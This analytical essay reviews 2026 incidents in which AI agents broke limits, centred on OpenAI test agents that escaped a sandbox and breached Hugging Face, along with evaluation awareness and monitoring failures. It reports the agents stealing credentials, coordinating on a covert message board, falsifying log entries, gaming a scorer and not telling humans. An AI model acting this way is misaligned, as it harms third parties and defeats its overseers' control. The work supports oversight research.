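All these results are harder to interpret if the models know they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. For Siren, Clubic reports that the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29 and 36 percent. These numbers don't form a single trend, because the models and scenarios were different, but suspicion is now common in at least some tests.

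Both a model's task and its surroundings can contain clues that it is being tested. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an open-source agent that AISI ran in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Running at a testing institute is good evidence that an agent is being tested, however realistic its task looks.

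Suppose a misaligned model breaks a limit in 10 percent of the tests it mistakes for real situations, and never in a test it recognises. The table gives its chance of completing 100 tests without breaking a limit.

| Tests it recognises | Tests it takes for real | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 0.003% |
| 21 | 79 | 0.02% |
| 67 | 33 | 3% |
| 95 | 5 | 59% |
| 99 | 1 | 90% |

On these assumptions, a rise from 2 to 21 percent in the share of tests the model recognises does little harm, because the other 79 of 100 tests are still more than enough to expose it. Good behaviour becomes weak evidence only once the model recognises nearly all the tests that could expose it, but there may be fewer than 100 of those. If only 30 tests offer a real chance to break a limit, and the model recognises those 30 because the opportunity looks too convenient, the other 70 won't expose it.

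In Siren, Sonnet 5.5 suspected a test in 67 percent of scenarios, and its rate of misaligned use was at most 1.6 percent. Even if all the misaligned use happened in the other 33 percent, the rate there would have been under 5 percent, well below Mythos 5's overall rate of 25.8 percent. The suspicions that Anthropic detected are therefore too few to explain the whole improvement.

But Sonnet 5.5 may have had suspicions that it didn't write down. It would need to have recognised about 94 percent of the scenarios as tests, while giving a detectable sign in only 67 percent, to have misused the bait as often as Mythos 5 in the scenarios it took for real. That is a large gap, but the study doesn't rule it out. Infobae reports that Anthropic can't tell whether its models leave the sandbox less often because they sense a test or because training produced both traits. OpenAI, discussing its results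 for Astra, says that researchers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*, O'Rahilly said that in other experiments Claude appeared to respect limits better when it believed the situation was real. A model might reasonably think that breaking a rule in an exercise harms nobody, in which case tests would exaggerate how often it crosses limits in ordinary use. The agents in AISI's July runs may have mistaken real people for part of an exercise, though AISI says the evidence on this is mixed.

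Tests would instead make a model that is hiding its aims look better than it is. Developers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting every score in the same direction, because they would first need to know whether the model was hiding its aims.

### More realistic tests and a model known to be misaligned

One way to reduce the problem is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where they could sabotage safety research. The four models they tested did little better than chance at telling transcripts of these simulations from records of real use. AISI applied the method to three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5) and found no sabotage by any of them.

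This is better evidence than good behaviour in a test that a model can easily recognise. But AISI notes that the method might miss a sophisticated model that would commit sabotage only when it was confident of success.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 leaves a similar gap. Anthropic says it found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-running strategic deception or evasion of oversight. During external testing, however, a partner saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The two findings may differ partly because open rule-breaking is much easier to detect than successful concealment.

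Researchers can learn more about what their tests miss by using a model they already know is misaligned. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a model that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned. In simulations it was more willing than production models to escape sandboxes, attack infrastructure and get around safety controls, yet it could still look largely normal on broad safety evaluations. Developers who relied only on those evaluations might have released it. Tests that gave the model a specific limit to break were better at exposing the misalignment.

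## Real breakouts of 2026 and how long they went unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. The case is a good test of the five links because several parties wrote detailed accounts of it. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline, often exact to the minute. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why.

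METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### How the agents got round the limit

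The agents had no direct internet access but still needed to install software. OpenAI therefore gave them an internal server that supplied software packages, and the restriction leaked through it.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't open. OpenAI had set an impossible task by mistake. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't access, and it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found the note left notes of their own, and the server became a message board. They used the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't need a security flaw.

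By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed both an agent using the board and forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports no attempt to contain the behaviour until July.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most a model could do. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm because something was scanning the research network from inside. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test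 could continue.

The agents kept going, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. An alarm on 5 July led responders to find that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the server down that day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or how much it mattered.

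Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs in METR's records began at about 21:00 UTC, and an agent reached the internet through the new server at 00:06 the next day.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Over the next three days, agents set up a new message board and collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker, one of the processes that handle users' datasets, to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

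Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the agents. The company uses an AI system to sort its security signals, and discovered the break-in when several of those signals fitted together. It shut the agents out on 13 July. It later estimated that they had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, as quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Much of that time fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

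Most of the agents had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. OpenAI's alarm came a week later, so this was probably not a response to the attack. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a larger intrusion that Sunday.

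*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put about 4,900 of them, or 28 percent, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got into the production systems. Each of these was a chance to catch the agents, but Hugging Face recovered the actions only afterwards, from logs on an outside computing environment that the agents had taken over, and nobody seems to have been watching that environment at the time.

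OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to files the agents had stored outside the company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

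### Four warnings

| Date | What was visible | Who noticed | What OpenAI did | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No containment reported | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | A monitoring tool, then responders | Let the test continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Server outage, then signs of administrator-level control | Monitoring systems, then responders | Replaced the server and resumed tests two days later | 6 days before |
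| 19 July | Unusual activity by internal accounts | A monitoring tool | Stopped the test that day and made the connection on 20 July | 8 days after |

OpenAI could act quickly once it had decided to. On 5 July, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and had the replacement server running by 01:16 the next day. On 19 July, the alarm came at 12:03, and they began stopping the test at 17:37. Each response took about five and a half hours. The June alarm came 14 days before the breach, about 60 times as long as either response took.

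Five and a half hours was still too slow on 19 July. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alarm, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 OpenAI secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar items). These included credentials for the sensors of the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. By 16:48 an agent had created an administrator account on the package server.

OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the monitoring credentials, and by then the alarm had already gone off. But if the agents had obtained them on 18 July, they might have been able to interfere with the alarm. One compromised system gave agents a way towards both the barriers and the monitor, so the two might not have failed independently. OpenAI now wants separate, overlapping controls for prevention, detection and response, and says these should account for attacks on the controls themselves.

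### What the agents were after

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the hour when the most agents joined. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, did the classification, and METR didn't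 have time to check the results carefully.

The agents had already worked out the answers that the test expected, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would check their records and reject any answer reached by a forbidden route. They broke into another company to get information about this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

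This was reward hacking, and METR's account contains no sign of a plan to escape human control. Still, METR classified 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure. Many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something useful. This fits the instrumental convergence hypothesis and is considerably better evidence for it than the hide-and-seek experiment Carlsmith had in 2021.

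Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent decided to stay out, and another avoided actions that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering. Far more often, agents carried on after noting that their peers were taking part.

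None of the agents told a human what they had found. METR searched about 1,300 agent records and identified three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents saw no way to report it, and others thought it wasn't their job. A reporting tool like the one in Anthropic's Siren tests might therefore have helped, but it probably wouldn't have been enough. The agents were also strongly inclined to help one another, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. Developers that rely on copies of a model to report on each other should take this into account.

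### Which links held

The limit clearly blocked something the agents were trying to do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. Kovacs describes a research model that fits this pattern, which tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's connection failed. OpenAI likewise found that models in training probed their surroundings most when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

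The agents took many overt steps too. The part of the package server that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From a first look at a sample of the rest, METR estimated that less than 5 percent came from ordinary software installation, so anyone who examined that part of the server would have found mostly misuse. The agents also crashed the server, which people were bound to notice.

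People and monitoring tools picked up signs of the breakouts, but no one recognised what they meant. The kind of test may partly explain this. An agent in a cybersecurity test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so signs of hacking are much weaker evidence of an escape than they would be from an agent filling in spreadsheets. The staff on call in June may have taken the signs for normal test behaviour. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's decision, though it says that with hindsight some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

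In July, OpenAI treated the incident as a software flaw. It repaired the flaw, reported it to the server software's maker and restarted the tests with the same agents, which were good at finding such flaws and had a reason to look for them. OpenAI says the agents that set up a board on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet route were open. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software copied the hidden original and received full credit. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems became more frequent during one training run. If developers miss an overt step during training, they waste a warning, and the model may also learn to take that step again.

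The response failed in June because OpenAI let the test continue, and in July because it closed a route without dealing with the behaviour. The five links did not have equal odds, and this case suggests that OpenAI would have gained most from a rule about what to do when agents cross a boundary, and much less from another sensor.

The last link also held, because the agents tried immediately. Each had one task, a limited budget for it, and nothing to gain once the run was over, so they behaved like the short-sighted AI in Carlsmith's coffee example. They also made little effort to hide from people. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their aim was to deceive the scorer, and they discussed this openly in their reasoning. The breach is good evidence that leaky limits expose impatient agents, but hardly any evidence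 about patient ones.

### What OpenAI's newer monitors would have caught

The tests lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI ran the review system from Codex, its coding product, on a set of the agents' records. In that system, another model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record OpenAI tried. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

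A day's warning would have been enough for a team that can respond in five and a half hours, but OpenAI had much more warning than that in June and still let the test continue. The bigger improvement may be a new rule for severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test.

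These results have several limitations. OpenAI knew what it was looking for, and it says hindsight has made its reviews better at finding this type of behaviour. It gives no false-alarm rate. The agents also weren't trying to get past this reviewer. They put a great deal of effort into fooling a scorer they only imagined, so some would presumably have tried to fool a real reviewer that stood in their way.

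Reviews also depend on accurate records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI gave it, or about 7 percent. All the false entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones METR received.

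False alarms would probably have been manageable here. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, and 1,200 of them used the board. A monitor that flagged 90 percent of those 1,200 and 1 percent of the rest would produce 1,080 real alerts and 188 false ones, so 85 percent of its alerts would be real. Axelsson's warning about false alarms applies to rare intrusions, and misbehaviour was common in this test.

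The safeguards in OpenAI's products may also prevent much of this behaviour. OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software it uses in Codex could reduce their tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of its earlier level, though this result is also preliminary. It is reassuring about the products, but developers will still want to test models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and the limits around a model matter most during those tests.

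### How long each breach of a limit lasted

The Hugging Face case involved several separate breaches of limits, which went unnoticed for very different lengths of time. The table also includes the AI Security Institute's July runs, in which agents with open internet access acted outside their instructions.

| Limit | Technical barrier? | Visible sign | First crossed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
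| No messages between OpenAI's agents | Not on the package server | Notes on the server | 12 May | An internal team | About 14 days |
| No internet access, first route | Yes | Forbidden connections | 26 May | An internal team | Little or none |
| No control of the package server | Yes | Outage and unknown accounts | 26 June | Responders, after an alarm | 9 days |
| No internet access, second route | Yes | Forbidden connections | 8 July | Responders, after a later alarm | About 12 days |
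| Hugging Face's production systems | Yes | Several security signals | 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's cloud accounts | Yes | Unusual account activity | 19 July | A monitoring tool | Same day |
| AI Security Institute's permitted targets | No, instructions only | Unusual outgoing data | 25 July | General security monitoring | 3 days |

Some dates are approximate. OpenAI says only that its team saw the forbidden connections in May around the time they began, and Hugging Face hasn't given the hour of its first alert. The delay also depends on what counts as noticing. A monitoring tool reacted to the agents' scanning on 27 June, a day after they took over the package server, but responders didn't recognise the takeover until 5 July.

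Only some of these are full escapes. Agents got past a technical barrier to reach the internet, control the package server and enter Hugging Face. The Institute's agents faced no such barrier. The message board is somewhere in between, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart but had given them all access to the same server.

An agent that gets past a barrier has shown its developers that it can and will do so. If it oversteps where there is no barrier, it may have misunderstood its instructions, and its developers learn more about their test setup than about its ability to escape. The distinction makes no difference to an outsider, such as the maintainer of a project the agent attacks.

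The Institute's case showed that overstepping can go unnoticed for days when nothing blocks it, but a barrier doesn't guarantee quick detection. OpenAI's agents got through one on 8 July, and twelve days passed before anyone at OpenAI linked their activity to Hugging Face. The barrier made the agents' connections illegitimate, but that helps only if such connections trigger an alarm and somebody responds.

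In the same period, starting on 9 July, agents also replaced a program that OpenAI's tests rely on with their own version, to get a test system to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system did. If the program had run, agents would have controlled part of the test. OpenAI reports no alarm about the substitution before 19 July, so it probably went unnoticed for at least ten days.

### The escapes nobody has found

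The table includes only escapes that someone eventually noticed, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose half of all escapes take one month to find and half take a year. Six months after they all began, the record would contain only the quick half and show an average delay of one month, although the true average is six and a half months.

Noisy escapes are also overrepresented in the record because they are easier to detect. If ten noisy escapes each had a 90 percent chance of detection and ten quiet ones each had a 10 percent chance, people would on average find nine of the noisy ones and one of the quiet ones. They might then conclude that nine escapes in ten are noisy, when the true share is half.

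The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very conspicuous. They crashed a server, sent tens of thousands of messages and broke into a company that was monitoring its systems and willing to publish what it found. If they had only read public web pages through the package server, there would have been no victim to report it. They did read public pages this way in the early hours of 8 July, and OpenAI did not know for well over a week.

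After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It found that agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, 36 days before its team saw anything and 82 days before the breach. It also found agents improvising ways to communicate during training, sometimes to exchange answers. During one training run, the overall rate of this communication stayed fairly flat while the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply, a pattern nobody recognised as it developed.

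Searching old logs is a good way to find more breakouts of a kind people already know about. METR's largest set of records consisted of agents whose logs mentioned the main message board. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, tried to trace each to its author, and estimated that its records included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The estimate does not cover agents that escaped by some other means and never used the board. METR saw only one record from before 6 July. METR also mentions another group of agents that found the board after 13 July, outside the period it was investigating.

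Searches can miss even known behaviour. The AI classifier that METR used to look for false entries found 96 affected records but missed several that METR discovered in other ways, including one from the agent that had founded the board.

The overlap between two reviews can give a rough estimate of how many escapes both missed. Suppose one review of old logs finds 60 escapes, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second review has found half of the first one's cases. If it finds half of all escapes, there must be about 100 in total. The reviews have found 80 different escapes, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. Ecologists count wild animals in a similar way. The estimate assumes that the reviews are independent, and two AI reviewers looking for the same signs probably aren't. Their lists would overlap too much, which would make the estimate of missed escapes too low.

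An escaped agent might also change the logs. By 19 July agents had enough access to OpenAI's systems to make this feasible, and the next day OpenAI made the copy of the board that METR received. METR thinks it unlikely that anyone altered the board in an important way, since it saw agents try to delete messages and fail. It also thinks undetected tampering with individual agents' records is unlikely, because it found crude false entries but none of middling quality, which it would expect to see if some agents had learned to tamper without leaving a trace. This argument is reasonable for agents that were learning by trial and error in front of one another, but it would be weaker for a model that could work out a reliable method before using it.

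Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that data may have left the system even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction. Hugging Face's account grew as its investigators learned more. On 16 July the company didn't know which model was behind the attack and was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data.

Developers could measure part of the gap by hiding records of staged escapes among their old logs and counting how many a review finds. OpenAI is adding something similar to its live monitoring, with decoys to attract intruders and regular automated probes to test whether its controls work. Staged escapes can only imitate methods somebody has thought of, so even if a review found most of them, developers still wouldn't know how many real escapes had used unfamiliar methods.

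## What catching an AI in the act has been worth

A developer that catches an AI trying to escape may gain evidence about the AI's aims, a case to study, grounds to stop using the AI, and a way to persuade people who doubted the danger. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* that catching an AI substantially changes the situation and lowers the AI's chances of ever escaping.

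Few of the 2026 incidents were catches in the strict sense. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own a week later. A clearer example came in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says it learned of this from its monitor, a second model that watches the one in training.

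### Evidence about the AI's aims

An AI may break out of a sandbox to pass a test or to stay free of human control. Breaking out to pass a test is much weaker evidence that the AI wants power. But developers have to infer the motive from the act, and an AI with either motive may want internet access, passwords and more computing power.

Developers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the details of an attempt should change their view of the AI's motive. Suppose they start with a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an AI caught breaking a limit is seeking power rather than reward hacking. They then multiply those odds by how many times more likely the observed behaviour is in a power-seeking AI than in a reward-hacking one.

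| How likely the behaviour is under power-seeking, compared with reward hacking | New odds | Chance of power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1 to 18 | 5% |
| Equally likely | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 4 times as likely | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 9 times as likely | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 81 times as likely | 9 to 1 | 90% |

If a power-seeking AI and a reward-hacking AI would both have made the same escape attempt, catching the attempt doesn't help us tell which kind we have. Even if the attempt has a feature that is four times as likely with power-seeking as with reward hacking, reward hacking is still the more likely explanation, because it was more than four times as likely to begin with.

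The July agents' behavior gave evidence both for and against power-seeking. METR classified about two thirds of its sample as having a broader interest in credentials or computing infrastructure. A power-seeking AI would have this interest, but so might an agent that was stuck on an impossible task and hoped to find something useful. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, though they sometimes tried to fool automated graders. An AI that wanted to stay free would have had more reason to worry about the humans. If power-seeking makes the first finding four times as likely and the second a quarter as likely, the two cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 9.

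The number of agents matters less than the number of independent features they show. Starting from a 10 percent chance of power-seeking, three independent features that are each four times as likely under power-seeking would give odds of 64 to 9, or about 88 percent. Seeing one feature in three copies of the same model doesn't have this effect, because the copies probably share whatever caused it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all the agents on the message board ran on a single research model.

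Developers would learn more from behaviour that doesn't help with the task. Reward hacking would be a less plausible explanation if an agent kept trying to escape after its answer had passed, or tried to stop its developers from replacing it. Tests could create such situations, for example by giving an agent everything it needs for the task and still leaving an escape route open.

Catching a violation can still raise developers' estimate of the chance that a model seeks power, even if it doesn't help them distinguish power-seeking from reward hacking. Suppose they initially think there is an 80 percent chance that a model respects limits, an 18 percent chance that it is a reward hacker and a 2 percent chance that it seeks power. A model that respects limits would commit a certain violation 1 percent of the time, by mistake, and either of the others would commit it half the time. After seeing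 the violation, the developers should revise the chances to about 7, 83 and 9 percent. Reward hacking is still nine times as likely as power-seeking, but both have become more likely because the chance that the model respects limits has fallen so far.

OpenAI attributes the July behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents, which fits what investigators found. But the September model escaped during training, a different setting, so agents may not need that exact combination. A model's tendency to break limits matters to anyone deciding how much access to give it, whatever the reason for the tendency.

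### A case to study

Developers can use a caught attempt to check whether their repairs work. In a separate case, OpenAI took a small set of situations in which a model that works on long tasks had misbehaved, and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, a resource had disappeared and the model started exploring other machines without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees, which it tried and failed to enter. That rating is lenient, since the July breach also grew out of agents probing their surroundings when something was missing.

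Developers who build a safeguard after studying ten incidents should expect it to do well when they replay those ten, so the replays are a weak test. They would learn more by leaving a few incidents unstudied until the safeguard is built, and then testing it on those.

Catching one incident can also uncover others. After the July breach, OpenAI began a broad review of what its agents had done. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to the agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of those organisations might never have found out otherwise.

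The September catch benefited people outside the AI industry too. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until after OpenAI contacted them.

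### Grounds to stop using the model

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the cybersecurity test from running. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. It took OpenAI nine days to find and stop every version, although nothing suggests that the model was trying to survive.

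OpenAI had built this model for research and never planned to sell it, so stopping it cost much less than withdrawing a product would have. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, and GPT-5.6 was still on sale when OpenAI published its report in August. There are reasons to treat the two differently, since the research model did most of the damage and customers' versions of GPT-5.6 have safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. Still, we can learn little from the July case about whether a developer would withdraw a profitable model.

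OpenAI can now stop a model much faster. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that gives or refuses permission each time a model is about to produce output. According to The Insider, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its task. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't run until it recovers.

Stopping a model takes longer if people have to decide first. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, Control Room would end the activity about half an hour after an alert that staff couldn't dismiss. On 19 July, the activity would have ended more than two hours before agents read the company's stored secrets.

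### What companies and governments did

Several of the measures that companies and governments took after July had other causes, wholly or partly.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Reported cause | Did a catch cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 July | OpenAI stops the research model and related models | Breach of Hugging Face | Yes |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run until 28 August | The breach and the abilities of its next model | Partly |
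| August | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments | Security concerns, after its models had breached outside organisations | Probably |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model's internet access | Yes |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Only in tests |
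| Public by 30 September | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates AI companies | Inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach | No |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Wider concern about AI safety | Unclear |
| November to January | Anthropic delays its next model | A higher safety standard | No, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to both the breach and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds. The second cause resembles one of Bostrom's ability tripwires and did not come from catching an AI in the act. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level, less than three weeks after tracing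 the breach to its own agents, so it is hard to know how long the company would have paused for the breach alone.

The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when the run restarted, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

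On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The order of events suggests that the breaches contributed to these decisions, but Anthropic was also watching its main rival deal with a similar problem.

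The behaviour of agents on US government websites that summer probably didn't start OpenAI's September pause, though it may have affected how long the pause lasted. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the two. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing the incidents. In one of them, agents found keys giving access to data at the Department of Education, though they ended up collecting only public information. But OpenAI says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September, the day the research model reached the outside chatbot and five days before OpenAI announced the pause.

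Days after the public learned of the pause, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI hadn't caught it escaping into anyone's systems. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product over bad test results, which may have counted for more after two months of real incidents.

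### Who was persuaded

On 22 July, Fortune (2026) asked whether the breach was the warning shot that would finally produce AI safety rules. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it in August.

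A letter from AI company employees also appeared in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a landmark for causes that AI protest groups and other safety organisations had been working on. The post credits two organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with much of the work behind the letter, so the employees' concern wasn't simply a spontaneous reaction to the breach. An incident may persuade more people when somebody is ready to organise those who already agree.

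Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few other people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. The federal government's response was mild. The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and not enforceable in court. On the same day, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. An FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it can't have been a response to the disclosure.

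The clearest change was in what AI companies' leaders said they wanted. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better. Exame points out that no such agreement exists yet and the limit would be hard to define. One measure Pachocki suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but companies test this on different data, and a model can become more capable in later training without its score changing.

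Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no specific incident or concern had caused the delay. The delay therefore doesn't count as a result of catching an AI in the act, unless the year's incidents influenced the higher standard Anthropic says it was trying to meet.

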